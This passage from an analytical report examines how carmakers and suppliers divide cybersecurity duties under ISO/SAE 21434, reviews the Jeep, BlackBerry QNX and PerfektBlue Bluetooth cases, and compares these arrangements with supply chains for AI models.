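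The number of documents is also a problem. The supplier alone is responsible for 14 of the documents that VDA would have the carmaker read on site. Ford's chief executive says that 150 companies write software for its vehicles. A carmaker with agreements with 150 suppliers would have to visit 150 places to read all 2,100 documents.

Frese and colleagues offer a sensible way to reduce the work for functional safety. They advise carmakers to look at engineering documents, not only presentations and process descriptions. The carmaker should compare each of its safety requirements with the supplier's version to see whether the supplier understood it. Spot checks can be enough for the detailed software and hardware requirements below that level.

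They report that pilot projects in chassis electronics and driver assistance applied their process successfully, but they don't say how many faults the reviews caught, so it is hard to tell how much a carmaker misses by reading only a sample.

A model provider could use the same rule for its safety tests, by publishing a summary and letting customers read the full results at its offices. This might work for a bank or a government department, but it wouldn't work for thousands of small application builders, because the provider couldn't host them all and most of them couldn't spare an expert to send. They would need someone to read the results for all of them, as an approval authority can do with information that a car supplier wants to keep confidential.

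### Contracts, indemnities and certificates

An interface agreement is easy to confuse with other documents that a carmaker and its supplier exchange.

A service contract sets out what the supplier will provide and what the customer will pay. The interface agreement may make the supplier responsible for fixing flaws in the infotainment unit, but clause 7 does not require the agreement to state a price. If the companies have agreed on payment for only five years of updates, the supplier will probably want more money in the sixth. German car companies also use a "service interface agreement", or LSV, which divides the tasks of a development project among everyone involved. This makes it closer to the interface agreement than to a service contract. VDA notes that the LSV can be used alongside the cybersecurity agreement.

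An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses. A supplier might do all its tasks properly and still owe the carmaker money under an indemnity, or neglect a task and owe nothing because its contract limits its liability. Clause 7 does not address who pays for losses. Other parts of the standard mention contracts and insurance as ways to share or transfer risk.

A certificate describes a company or its processes. BSI's *Road vehicles guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering* covers a company's cybersecurity management system and gives no guidance on assessing the security of a particular product. VDA QMC likewise states that its assessments do not include an in-depth technical analysis. An infotainment supplier with an excellent certificate could still have agreed to do very little for a particular car.

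Wilson calls the interface agreement a legally binding document, and Sii Poland recommends that all the companies sign it for that reason. But the standard defines it only as an agreement between customer and supplier, so a carmaker that wants to enforce it should make sure it is part of the contract.

*Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) examines how a carmaker handles vulnerabilities in software-defined vehicles, cars whose functions depend heavily on software. In a 38-row matrix, it links each of the carmaker's duties to the evidence that would satisfy it. It finds 19 links that exist only by contract, including those for sharing information with a supplier and agreeing on what to do about a vulnerability. If the contract doesn't cover these matters, the carmaker still has its duties but may have no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

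### Tasks that belong to both companies

The weak point of the VDA matrix is the 17 work products for which both companies are responsible, including all six on monitoring and vulnerabilities.

Joint responsibility is harmless when the companies do separate jobs that share a name. According to a note in the matrix, the carmaker does the threat analysis and the supplier checks it. Wilson's example is training, where the supplier trains its own staff on the part and the customer trains its staff to use the part properly in the larger system. He adds that usually only one company is responsible for a task. For example, the supplier alone runs static analysis, an automated inspection of code, on the software it writes.

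Some duplication is useful. If the carmaker and the supplier follow different security researchers and databases, they will probably hear of more flaws than either would alone.

Triage is more difficult because someone has to judge whether a piece of security news matters to a particular part. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the infotainment unit's Bluetooth software. The supplier finds the report because it searches the news for the name of that software, but the carmaker misses it because it searches only for the names of its direct suppliers.

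The supplier's engineers conclude that the flaw is harmless, because a driver has to approve every new phone before it can connect. They don't know that the carmaker has switched this approval off in one of its car models. Both companies have done their monitoring, but the carmaker never hears of the flaw that leaves those cars open to attack.

VDA partly addresses this with a note that the companies should tell each other, or agree on, how much information is enough to count as an event or incident. The note does not specify which company decides if they disagree, or require the supplier to pass on flaws it considers harmless.

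The standard's rule on vulnerabilities doesn't close the gap either, because it requires the companies to agree on what to do only once they have identified a vulnerability, and in this example the supplier has decided that there isn't one. Even when both companies accept that there is a problem, dividing the work at that point is difficult because the company that takes on the repair may also have to pay for it. Sii Poland warns of "finger-pointing" and advises companies to agree in advance on deadlines for disclosure and repair, and on how to escalate an incident.

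The carmaker's duties last until the last car of a type is out of use, but the supplier's support may end as soon as the agreement allows. If support ends after ten years and the cars last for twenty, the carmaker will spend the second decade responsible for software that it may have neither the knowledge nor the right to change. An agreement to tell each other when support will end warns the carmaker but does not give it a way to repair the software.

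The matrix lists only the supplier as responsible for the incident response plan, although the plan seems to need both companies. ISO/SAE 21434 calls for the plan to include a way to measure progress, such as the percentage of affected parts that have been repaired. The supplier can plan how to produce a patch, but it is usually the carmaker that knows how many cars have installed it. A carmaker that took the matrix literally could end up without a plan for its own share of the work.

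In *Collaborative Cybersecurity in a Shifting Automotive Supply Chain*, Oka and Vinzenz (2026) argue for more joint responsibility. They think software-defined vehicles are breaking down the old hierarchy of carmaker, tier 1 and tier 2, and that no company can deal with the resulting risks alone. They want companies to cooperate at every stage, including monitoring after release.

Monitoring within a single company is not enough, as the Bluetooth example shows. But companies can share what they know and still specify who decides. The matrix could split its single row for triage into several tasks, each assigned to one company. The supplier would report every flaw in its code within a fixed number of days, however minor it seemed. The carmaker would decide whether the flaw mattered in its cars. The supplier would then deliver a patch by an agreed date, and the carmaker would install it.

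The companies behind the pharmacy assistant could do the same. If their agreements only required everyone to monitor the assistant, each company could assume that another had noticed the wrong answer about the two medicines. It would be better if the agreements had the pharmacy chain report every suspected error to the application builder, the builder decide whether to switch the feature off, and the model provider announce model changes in advance. The builder can negotiate the first two duties with the pharmacy chain, but it may have to accept whatever notice the provider's standard terms offer.

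## What happened when supplied car software failed

Journalists and regulators have documented three cases well enough to show roughly which company failed at which duty. The cases involve a hacked Jeep in 2015, BlackBerry's QNX operating system in 2021, and flaws in OpenSynergy's Bluetooth software. Only the Bluetooth case came after UN Regulation 155 became compulsory for new car types in the EU. The Jeep and QNX cases illustrate the problems regulators wanted to solve but provide little evidence about whether the regulation solved them.

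### The Jeep and its radio

In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it on a Missouri highway. They got in through the cellular connection of the car's Uconnect infotainment system, which came from the tier 1 supplier Harman. From there they reached the brakes and other systems, according to Autoblog.

On 23 July, Fiat Chrysler filed a recall report for about 1.4 million vehicles with two types of Harman radio. Claims Journal calls the recall the first formal car safety campaign in response to a cybersecurity threat. Fiat Chrysler promised to send out USB drives with new software. Politicians criticised the company for not reporting the problem sooner.

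The recall covered only Fiat Chrysler's own vehicles. Six days later, the American regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Harman, because the supplier could tell it which other carmakers had bought similar units and how similar they were. Harman's chief executive, Dinesh Paliwal, said the flaw was "unique to Chrysler" because carmakers modify the systems they buy, especially for expensive cars. In the Jeep, a loophole in the internal cellular network had exposed the CAN bus, which carries messages between a car's control units.

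Paliwal had an obvious interest in saying so, but NHTSA came to much the same conclusion when it closed the inquiry in January 2016. *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi* (Hackett, 2016) reports that the regulator cleared Volkswagen, Audi and Bentley, which used similar Harman systems. NHTSA's summary states that the Audi and Bentley units had several layers of security and kept different kinds of communication apart. Their infotainment systems also connected differently to the rest of the car.

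The case is a good argument for making the carmaker check the whole vehicle. A flaw in a radio is more dangerous if the radio can send messages to the brakes than if it can only change the music. But the radios differed as well as the cars, and NHTSA's summary doesn't separate the two effects, so it doesn't show whether an Audi with the Jeep's radio would have been safe. NHTSA also relied on technical information it received during the inquiry, and its summary mentions no attempt to hack the other cars.

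The failure was in evaluation, and Fiat Chrysler was responsible for most of it. Only the carmaker could have tested whether someone who broke into the radio could reach the brakes. Harman's share is harder to judge. Harman had delivered better-protected units to other customers, though those customers may have designed the protection themselves. Fiat Chrysler may have turned down such protection to save money, or may never have heard of it. An interface agreement would at least have recorded who had to decide whether to include it.

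Application builders can create the same difference with a single AI model. One pharmacy assistant might only display the model's answers, while another might let the model change prescription records directly. The same model error would do more damage in the second product, and the model provider might not know that product exists.

### BlackBerry and the users it could not name

QNX is an operating system for machines that have to react within a fixed time. BlackBerry licenses it to carmakers and suppliers, including BMW, Ford, Toyota and Bosch, and to makers of other equipment. In June 2021 BlackBerry said that more than 195 million vehicles had QNX.

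Older versions of BlackBerry's QNX operating system had a flaw in calloc, a function that reserves memory for a program. The function multiplies the number of items to be stored by the size of each one. If the result is larger than the computer can represent, it wraps round to a small number, so the program gets far less memory than it needs and may write past the end of it. CISA's *BadAlloc Vulnerability Affecting BlackBerry QNX RTOS* (2021), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that an attacker who controlled those two numbers and the later writes to memory could crash the device or run code on it.

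In April 2021, Microsoft warned of a family of such flaws in several companies' products, without naming BlackBerry. Several of the affected companies announced the flaws together with the agency in May, but BlackBerry waited until 17 August. According to the business news site Verdict, which retells a Politico report based on anonymous sources, BlackBerry spent the months in between arguing with the agency about whether the flaw existed and whether to announce it. The company preferred to tell its direct customers privately, to avoid alerting attackers.

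This is a respectable reason for keeping quiet, and security researchers often do the same while a supplier prepares a patch. But a supplier can privately warn only the companies it knows are using its software. The same sources said that BlackBerry had told the US government it didn't know where its software ended up. Its licensees build QNX into devices and sell them to other companies, which may build them into other products.

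BlackBerry (2021) said on the day of the announcement that it had notified all potentially affected customers. Both accounts can be true if "customers" means the companies that hold a licence. BlackBerry knew who bought QNX, but second-hand evidence suggests it did not know everyone who used it. Part 573, the American rule that makes a supplier list the manufacturers that bought a defective part, might not have helped, because the list could have included only the licence holders.

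The patch had to pass down the same supply chain as the software. CISA told product makers to ask BlackBerry for it, and warned that those with their own versions of the operating system might have to write and test their own. It told users of safety-critical systems to ask the maker of their product. Some devices would have to go out of service to have their memory physically replaced. All of this depended on each company realising that its products contained QNX, which is why the public announcement mattered.

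BlackBerry did one part of its incident duty well by providing patches for software from 2012 or earlier. It was slow with the other part, warning the people at risk, and took about four months longer than Microsoft to say anything in public. The delay did no known harm, since neither BlackBerry nor the agency knew of any attacks. It is unclear how many cars had the flaw, because the 195 million vehicles include those with newer, unaffected versions.

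A model provider that finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model is in a worse position than BlackBerry. Private notice would miss most users, so the provider would have to warn everyone, including anyone who wants to exploit the fault.

### A Bluetooth patch that got stuck

PCA Cyber Security reported the four Bluetooth flaws to OpenSynergy on 17 May 2024. OpenSynergy confirmed them on 15 July and, according to its statement, supplied patches to its customers in September. Four months is a reasonable time for this work, but problems arose after OpenSynergy had supplied the patches.

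*PerfektBlue Bluetooth attack allows hacking infotainment systems of Mercedes, Volkswagen, and Skoda* (Paganini, 2025) gives the later dates from the researchers' advisory. By early June 2025, PCA had confirmed that the flaws affected several models of a fourth carmaker, and it alerted that company's security team. On 23 June, the carmaker replied that it had received neither a warning nor a patch through its supply chain. PCA published its findings on 7 July without naming the carmaker.

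CyberScoop wrote that "some" carmakers were still without the patch in June, but the researchers' timeline lists only this one. So there is one known failure among four carmakers. Other companies use the same software, and nobody has published how long the patch took to reach them.

OpenSynergy, the tier 2 supplier, failed in its evaluation duty because its testing missed the flaws. The worst of them let the software operate on an object in memory without checking that the object still existed. The later delay was a failure of the incident duty, but it is unclear which company was responsible. If OpenSynergy sent the patch to all its customers, as it says, then a company between it and the carmaker probably had the patch for nine months and didn't pass it on. But OpenSynergy may have overlooked a customer, or the warning may have reached the wrong department at the carmaker.

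The carmaker's own monitoring could hardly have made up for this. SecurityWeek's *Millions of Cars Exposed to Remote Hacking via PerfektBlue Attack* reports that PCA held back its findings so that the fixes could spread first. The secrecy protected drivers whose carmakers already had the patch, but it left a carmaker that hadn't been told about the flaw with little to find. Even a complete list of the software in its cars would have shown only that they used BlueSDK. The carmaker eventually heard about the problem from the researchers, who had no contract with it and no duty to tell it.

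### How dangerous the Bluetooth flaws were

PCA called the flaws critical and said that an attack needed at most one click from the user. It demonstrated them on infotainment units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. An attacker who took over one of these units could track the car's location, record conversations and copy the driver's contacts. PCA did not show that an attacker could then control the steering.

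heise online thought the danger "much lower than suggested". It pointed out that the worst of the four flaws scored 8.0 on the usual ten-point scale, which counts as high rather than critical. Volkswagen listed the obstacles. The attacker would have to be within about five to seven metres of the car, the infotainment system would have to be in pairing mode, which typically happens only once, and the driver would have to accept a pairing request with the wrong number on the screen. heise noted that attackers can extend the range. Although it doubted Volkswagen's assurance about the steering and brakes, it considered a successful attack so unlikely that there was little point in worrying about it.

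heise was probably right about the cars with these settings, but the settings of the fourth carmaker aren't public.

The low danger also doesn't excuse the nine months, because a carmaker has to know about a flaw before it can decide that it is harmless in its cars.

### Products with no contract at all

In these three cases, a chain of contracts connected the company that wrote the software to the company that sold the product, though some links worked badly. Many things that connect to a car have no such chain. For example, an owner may plug in a tracker bought online or use a stranger's charging station.

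Krishna Teja Medam examined these products in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*, the study with the 38-row matrix of a carmaker's duties. Medam collected 77 products from the target lists of a car-hacking contest and from public databases of security flaws, left out two that were sold only outside the EU, and sorted the other 75 by the EU rules that seemed to apply:

| Group | Products |
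|---|---|
| Probably under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products | 47 |
| Part of the vehicle, or on the vehicle's side of the line | 11 |
| No single set of rules clearly applies | 16 |
| Other | 1 |

Of the 47 products in the largest group, 26 came from independent makers, could affect a vehicle or one of its systems, and appeared in no carmaker's risk assessment. Medam found no provision that obliges the maker of such a product to warn a carmaker about a flaw. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to look for threats from any source, but the product's maker doesn't have to tell the carmaker anything. The Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting deadlines, but the reports go to authorities and users. Only a contract would give both companies a defined way to exchange warnings, and these companies have no contract with each other.

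The classification depends on how one reads the law. Under another reading that Medam considers possible, neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor Regulation 155 would cover 22 of the 47 products. The finding about warnings would be the same under both readings.

Medam then took seven real flaws and traced how far a warning would get under today's rules:

| Product | Flaw | How far the warning gets |
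|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Contact charging controller | 20 listed flaws | To a carmaker that follows charger news, but it can't tell whether anyone is exploiting them |
| Alpitronic charger | Default login details for its web page | Past the carmaker, whose search terms would not match it |
| MiCODUS GPS tracker | A built-in master password, in a device that can cut off the fuel | Not to the carmaker, which doesn't know the owner fitted it |
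| Bosch Drivelog Connector | Messages that could stop the engine | Not to the carmaker, for the same reason |
| Zero motorcycles | Malicious software over Bluetooth | To Zero, which fixed it, and a US agency |
| Volkswagen Group data service | Location data of about 800,000 vehicles exposed | To the group itself, which fixed it |
| Škoda Connect | Trip data exposed | To Škoda, which fixed it |

The tracker is the most worrying of these. Researchers began trying to reach MiCODUS in September 2021. The US government published a warning in July 2022, and the company had reportedly fixed its website and apps by September 2022. But a carmaker has no obvious reason to follow news about a tracker it never sold. Medam assumes that carmakers keep no records of devices that owners fit themselves, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

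Volkswagen and Škoda each fixed their flaw within about a month of hearing of it. Both flaws were in online services, and a company can change its own server without waiting for a supplier or a workshop, or for a driver to accept an update. Bluetooth software in a car would take longer to replace even if the carmaker had written it, so these two cases don't show that companies repair their own software faster than software they buy.

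Medam selected products with published flaws, so the counts don't describe the whole market. One person did all the sorting and rating, without a second rater. The legal finding is more reliable than the percentages because other lawyers and engineers can check it against the texts.

A separate study, UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, tested six add-on systems that let a phone control a car over Bluetooth. Three had robust security, but the other three had critical flaws that could let a stranger control vehicle functions. Installers splice such systems into the wiring for the door locks, immobiliser or ignition, and the owner may not know that one is there. After the researchers reported the flaws, one company greatly improved its system's security, so warning the maker can work. But the maker can be hard to find. Medam cites an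 earlier study of 77 American devices that plug into a car's diagnostic port, in which researchers found no contact for the makers of 30.

### What engineers say about unclear duties

Interviews give a better picture of ordinary work than individual failures do, and they suggest that people in the industry are often unsure who has to do what.

For *Organisation and communication problems in automotive requirements engineering*, Liebel, Tichy and colleagues (2016) held 14 interviews at a Swedish carmaker and an Austrian supplier. They wanted to know what goes wrong when companies decide and write down what a car or part should do. Unclear responsibilities came up in ten of the interviews. Some engineers said, for example, that it wasn't always clear which part of the test organisation tested which requirements.

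Liebel and colleagues then sent a questionnaire to people across the industry and got 31 usable replies, 23 of them from Sweden. At least ten respondents said they encountered unclear responsibilities weekly or daily, and most agreed that the problem needed attention. Carmakers and suppliers gave similar answers.

Two of the other complaints bear directly on the division of duties. Carmakers sometimes withhold information to protect their designs, so the engineers who receive a requirement don't know what it is for. Contracts can also discourage informal conversation. At the carmaker, even clarifying a requirement took an official change request to the supplier. An interface agreement can settle who does a task, but engineers will probably ask fewer questions about it if each one needs a formal request.

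The study isn't about cybersecurity, and its interviews predate Regulation 155. Some of the confusion may have cleared up since then, but more recent interviews suggest that some remains, at least inside the carmakers. *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, draws on interviews with security experts from six carmakers about how their engineering, production and online service divisions work together.

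Only four of the six carmakers had a strategy for managing security risks across divisions, and those four often applied it inconsistently. One division might rate risks in a spreadsheet and another in specialised software, using scales that weren't comparable. Divisions rarely told each other what they were assuming about each other's work.

Fraunhofer AISEC uses over-the-air software updates to illustrate the problem. Production has to put the right cryptographic keys into the car, the online service has to protect the keys that sign updates, and engineering has to make the car check each update properly. A mistake by any of the three could let an attacker install malicious software.

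This weakens one argument for holding a single company accountable, which is that the carmaker should see dangers no supplier would notice. A carmaker has several divisions, and perhaps none of them sees the whole car. Six interviews can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a regulator should ask who inside the company integrates the components, as well as which company is responsible.

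### How well the division works

The division of duties seems to work best where one company can carry out a duty by itself. OpenSynergy and BlackBerry repaired code they had written, and Fiat Chrysler recalled cars it had sold. The division works less well when a warning has to pass through several companies, since any of them can delay it and the last company can't tell that a warning is missing. Where no contract exists, there may be no one to send the warning to.

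That judgement rests on a handful of cases, and the way they came to light biases it. Outside researchers exposed the Jeep and Bluetooth flaws, and Microsoft's researchers found the family of flaws that included the one in QNX. A flaw that a supplier finds in its own tests and fixes before delivery goes unreported. Nobody counts the attacks that failed because a carmaker had separated the radio from the brakes, and Audi's and Bentley's precautions became public only because someone hacked a Jeep.

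The three cases involved no known criminal attacks, but this is also hard to interpret. The protections may have been good enough, or few criminals may have tried.

There is even less evidence about interface agreements in particular. None of these studies compares companies that use them with companies that don't. In the Bluetooth case, it isn't public whether the companies had such agreements or what they required, so the missing patch could mean that an agreement was badly written, that someone ignored a good one, or that there was none.

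Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Carmakers already report to their approval authorities at least once a year. If those reports included the dates when the supplier finished each patch and the carmaker received it, along with the share of cars that had installed it, an authority could see where patches are delayed and check whether companies with detailed agreements deliver them faster.

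## Components built before their use is known

An interface agreement suits a part that a supplier builds to a customer's order. But many car parts, including most of the chips, are general products whose makers finish the design before they know where the parts will go. ISO/SAE 21434 calls such a part "out-of-context", meaning "not developed in the context of a specific item". An item is the set of components that carries out one function of the vehicle, such as braking.

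The maker of an out-of-context component has to guess how customers will use it. Clause 6 of the standard requires the maker to write down its assumptions about the component's use and surroundings, including what the component will connect to, and to base its security requirements on them. A company that builds the component into its own product must then check whether the assumptions are right for that product. If one is wrong, the component or the product may have to change.

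Engineers call these guesses assumptions of use. The practice comes from functional safety and is older than the cybersecurity standard. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) discussed how hard it is to divide the safety work on such parts among the carmaker, tier 1 supplier and chip maker.

### How a chip maker writes its assumptions

*How to Approach Designs Targeting Automotive ISO 26262 Functional Safety Compliance*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, describes four kinds of assumption about a part: what it is for, what exactly it does, how it fits into the larger system, and how it connects to everything else.

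For example, Texas Instruments (2023) assumes for two of its processor families that a device outside the processor can detect when the processor has stopped responding, since a frozen processor can't be relied on to report that it has frozen. Buyers commonly meet this condition with a power supply chip that contains a watchdog timer, which reports a fault if the processor stops sending it a regular signal.

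Other assumptions are much broader. For another chip, Texas Instruments lists five, including that the buyer follows the data sheet, stays within the recommended operating conditions and uses the chip in one of the typical ways shown in a diagram. It warns that if a buyer can't meet one of them, the rest of the system may not be able to make up for it.

### How the buyer checks them

Microchip's *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements* pairs each assumption with a check. The chip it covers handles clock signals, the regular pulses that synchronize electronic parts.

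| Assumption | Buyer's check |
|---|---|
| Every power supply has capacitors that smooth out brief changes in voltage | Check the design and operation of the power supply |
| Clock signals have the right electrical terminations and arrive undistorted | Check that the signals are present and of good quality |
| Another processor can read the chip's status | Monitor the clock signals |

Microchip's *System-level Software Safety Requirements* adds that the buyer's software must monitor the chip's status and return the system to a safe state after a fault. An engineer could test this by causing a fault on purpose.

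A buyer that can't meet an assumption of use has three options, according to Microchip. It can show that another solution works about as well, or that the assumption doesn't matter because, for example, its product doesn't use that part of the chip. Otherwise it has to estimate how much more often the chip will fail dangerously. If it does none of these, Microchip's failure analysis is no longer valid for the product. This makes an assumption of use more informative than ordinary small print, because the buyer knows which of the maker's results it can no longer rely on if it ignores the condition.

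Software needs similar checks. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* tells the buyer to check whether the assumptions behind the software match the buyer's system and whether its specification meets the product's needs. The buyer then confirms that the software runs correctly on the actual hardware and tests it with the rest of the product.

An independent certificate for the part can make this easier but does not replace it. Design & Reuse's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification* explains that vendors analyse particular configurations and uses, which will "hopefully match" the customer's.

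These checks work only for assumptions that somebody wrote down. The maker of a Bluetooth program might not think to mention that the program relies on drivers to approve each new phone. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends that companies also write an assurance case, a structured argument for why their list of assumptions is complete. A reviewer can then ask whether the supplier has considered how the manufacturer will install the part, and whether the manufacturer has considered where people will use it. The reviewer may still miss something, but has an argument to criticise.

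### Parts with missing documents

ISO/SAE 21434 has a separate term, "off-the-shelf", for a component that isn't made for a particular customer and that a buyer can use without modifying it, such as a software library or an open-source program. The buyer can't assume that the maker followed the standard or wrote down any assumptions.

The buyer has to decide from the existing security documents whether the component can meet its requirements and suits the intended use. If the documents are insufficient, the buyer must do the missing work under requirement RQ-06-22. The standard gives the example of a component with too little information about its vulnerabilities. Nasser (2023) writes in *Automotive Cybersecurity Engineering Handbook* that the buyer inherits the component's risks.

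NXP, a large maker of car chips, notes in a company blog that many current systems contain chips and software older than the standard. Filling the gaps in their documentation can be expensive. It may require a retrospective design review or penetration tests, and moving to a newer part can be cheaper. A buyer without access to the design can only do the tests.

The maker of a free component can still do part of the security work. Eclipse S-CORE's *ISO/SAE 21434:2021(E)* lists the clauses of the standard that this open-source car software project considers relevant to its work. The project leaves out the clause on interface agreements because it is open source, and it leaves validation, production and the end of support to the company that builds the software into a product. It keeps the clauses on secure development, monitoring for vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The provider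 of an open-weight model could accept the same duties without signing a contract with anyone who downloads it.

### NXP's objection to interface agreements

NXP argues that interface agreements add little for out-of-context components. An interface agreement divides the work between a customer and supplier who are developing something together, but customers usually order a general-purpose chip after its development has ended. Customers also tend to have their own templates, so the chip maker has to record the same information again for each customer.

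Some customers add their own requirements to those in the standard. The standard requires secure coding rules but doesn't supply any, so customers write their own, and some specify which version of a tool must check the code. Different customers' rules may conflict, and rewriting a finished product for one customer may cost too much.

NXP would benefit from less paperwork, but it is right about development tasks, since there is no point in negotiating who will do work that is already complete. Its objection is weaker for the years after the sale. Flaws can still turn up in a finished chip, and the customer needs to know how soon the maker will report them and when support will end. NXP itself expects that customers may have to pay for long-term support, which would require an agreement. A short agreement about warnings, repairs and support, together with a public list of assumptions, would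 probably be enough.

NXP also wants the industry to agree on coding rules, a list of threats to chips and a way of rating attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 offers three rating methods, which NXP says can give entirely different results for the same attack.

One scheme NXP mentions is SESIP, which certifies the security of connected devices. Boggie (2023), in a presentation for the industry body GlobalPlatform, describes SESIP as fully independent third-party certification that always includes a search for vulnerabilities. Many customers could then rely on one examination of a chip instead of each asking the maker for separate evidence.

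### A model's safety report as a list of assumptions

A foundation model is more like one of NXP's chips than an infotainment unit built for a particular car. The provider trains the model before learning of the pharmacy assistant, and the companies behind the assistant choose from existing models. A model also has a much wider range of possible uses than a chip.

The nearest thing to a chip's safety manual is the provider's safety report, which describes what it tested and found, together with its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do. Providers don't write these documents as lists of assumptions, but a buyer can read them that way. Suppose that the provider of the pharmacy assistant's model had published these five statements:

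| Provider's statement | Could the application builder check it? |
|---|---|
| A qualified person must review medical answers | Yes. It can make the pharmacist confirm each answer, but only the pharmacy chain can see whether pharmacists really read them |
| We tested the model mainly in English | Yes. It can test the other languages its customers use, or switch them off |
| The model sometimes invents facts | Partly. It can measure errors on known pairs of medicines but can't try every question |
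| Our test results assume that our filters are on | Partly, if the provider runs the filters. With an open-weight model, the builder has to install and test its own |
| The model gives no significant help with making biological weapons | No. Few builders have the experts to repeat the tests |

The first statement is a condition the buyer must meet, like the need for a watchdog timer, while the last is a claim about the model itself. ISO/SAE 21434 requires the company that integrates an out-of-context part to validate the maker's security claims as well as its assumptions. A small application builder couldn't do that here, so it would have to trust the provider or rely on an independent assessor.

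A customer that breaks a usage policy may lose access to the model, whereas one that ignores an assumption in Microchip's manual learns that a specific analysis no longer applies. The pharmacy assistant's builder would benefit from being told, for instance, that the provider's accuracy figures don't hold for questions in Spanish.

The best precedent for such a document comes from another car standard, ISO 21448, which covers parts that work as designed but perform badly in some circumstances, such as a camera facing a low sun. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard to software that plans a car's path, treating the software as an out-of-context component. The supplier documents its assumptions, the component's known weaknesses, and the circumstances that trigger those weaknesses. The carmaker then checks whether the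 assumptions hold in the whole vehicle.

A model provider could likewise report weaknesses, such as answers about doses becoming less reliable when the patient's record is very long. The builder could then shorten the records or test the long ones more thoroughly. The provider could report only the weaknesses it had found.

### Contracts for machine-learned car parts

Carmakers already buy machine-learned parts, which driver assistance systems use to recognise pedestrians, lanes and traffic signs. In *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and a company that labels training data to learn why companies found it so hard to specify the data and labels they needed.

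Carmakers and suppliers struggled to define how well a component had to perform. One engineer complained that customers set very abstract requirements, such as never missing a single pedestrian. No supplier can guarantee that, and it gives the people building the part little guidance. Carmakers pressed suppliers for measurable quality standards, but suppliers also found them hard to devise. Even written specifications could be interpreted differently. In one case, hundreds of people labelling images from the same instructions gave one type of object different labels in different pictures.

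One interviewee described the traditional way to buy a part, in which a carmaker sends a drawing to five vendors and picks the cheapest. This was already hard with ordinary software and "like impossible" with machine learning. The interviewee's company instead chose suppliers with whom it could discuss changes without reopening commercial negotiations each time. Another interviewee said the companies didn't fully know at the start under which conditions a system would work. They discovered its limits during development and restricted its use accordingly. A supplier in this position can't list every assumption before the work begins.

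The carmaker was still responsible. An interviewee said that the company had to prove its own due diligence and find out which data the supplier had used, rather than simply accept the supplier's assurance that the part would work. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid conventional sourcing for such parts and record how they select their training data.

The study is small, covers the Swedish car industry and dates from 2021 and 2022, before most companies had built anything on a large language model. Its results also suggest that contracts weren't the main worry. Participants at a workshop of 25 people from the industry voted on which business issues mattered most. Tools for working together got 22% of the 46 votes, transparency got 20%, and contracts got 7%, or about three votes.

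The builder of the pharmacy assistant would have the same difficulty if it asked the fine-tuner for a model that never misses a dangerous combination of medicines. It could instead ask for a minimum score on a fixed set of known combinations, with a procedure for adding new ones. That might work with a fine-tuner that needs the business, but a large model provider is unlikely to offer thousands of small customers the close partnership that the carmakers wanted.

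### The argument from cars to AI

Reed and colleagues argue that companies that adapt a model one after another resemble a manufacturing supply chain, a comparison they credit to Hacker, Engel and Mauer. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, studies AI as a global value chain and asks how the firms that make the models gain power over the firms that use them.

The argument for dividing duties in AI as carmakers do has three premises and a conclusion:

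1. In both industries, each company knows things about the product that the others don't.
2. The car industry manages this by making one company accountable for the whole product and having the companies agree in writing on who does what.
3. AI supply chains resemble car supply chains in the respects that make this arrangement work.
4. AI companies should therefore divide their duties in the same way.

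The first premise is well supported. The second is only partly true, because warnings and patches have failed to get from one car company to another. The third is the most doubtful. A difference between the industries weakens that premise if, for example, it keeps the accountable company from getting what it needs from its suppliers or makes the company's checks go out of date quickly.

Reed and colleagues favour a more cautious approach, in which the regulated firm that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but companies earlier in the chain would also be responsible for risks according to what they contributed, knew and could control.

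### Who sets the terms

A carmaker tells its tier 1 supplier what to build, whereas an application builder usually has to take the model a provider offers. This is partly because the supplier makes parts to order, while the model is a general-purpose product. A carmaker can't have a finished general-purpose chip redesigned either.

But NXP's complaints also show how much power its customers have, since they can insist on their own templates and coding rules and NXP has to respond. Few application builders could impose such demands on a model provider. Foster also sees power as concentrated in the leading AI firms, though competition between them has led some to release models openly, which may help other firms learn from them.

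Most application builders would therefore gain little from a right to negotiate an interface agreement. They would gain more from a standard set of documents that every provider had to supply to every customer. A regulator would probably have to require these documents, or large customers would have to demand them for the rest.

### Abilities found after release

Engineers design a chip's functions, but a model provider discovers many of a model's abilities by testing, and other people may find more after release. In 2022, for example, researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a question made existing language models much better at arithmetic. A discovery like this can invalidate an assumption that seemed true when the provider wrote it.

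Ordinary parts also have flaws that are discovered late, and ISO/SAE 21434 allows for this. A company that plans to reuse a part must analyse it again if the known attacks have changed, even if the part has not. A provider could treat its assumptions in the same way by dating them and sending corrections to its customers.

AI agents are a harder case. A user gives an agent a goal, but the agent chooses its own steps and can use tools or other AI systems. Reed and colleagues cite work suggesting that an agent's behaviour can drift as it has more interactions. Testing an agent once, when it goes into a product, therefore reveals less about how it will behave later.

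### Models that change or disappear

The chip in a finished car is still the one the carmaker tested. But the provider of a hosted model can replace or withdraw it at any time, and the builder's test results then apply to a model that its customers no longer use. Carmakers have a milder form of this problem when suppliers directly update the software in the components they supply.

Besides announcing changes, a provider could keep old versions available for a stated period so that builders could repeat their tests before switching. Electronic Design recommends that a car software component come with tests showing that it behaves the same after installation. A language model may word the same answer differently each time, so the pharmacy assistant's builder would have to test whether the answers were still safe rather than whether the wording was identical.

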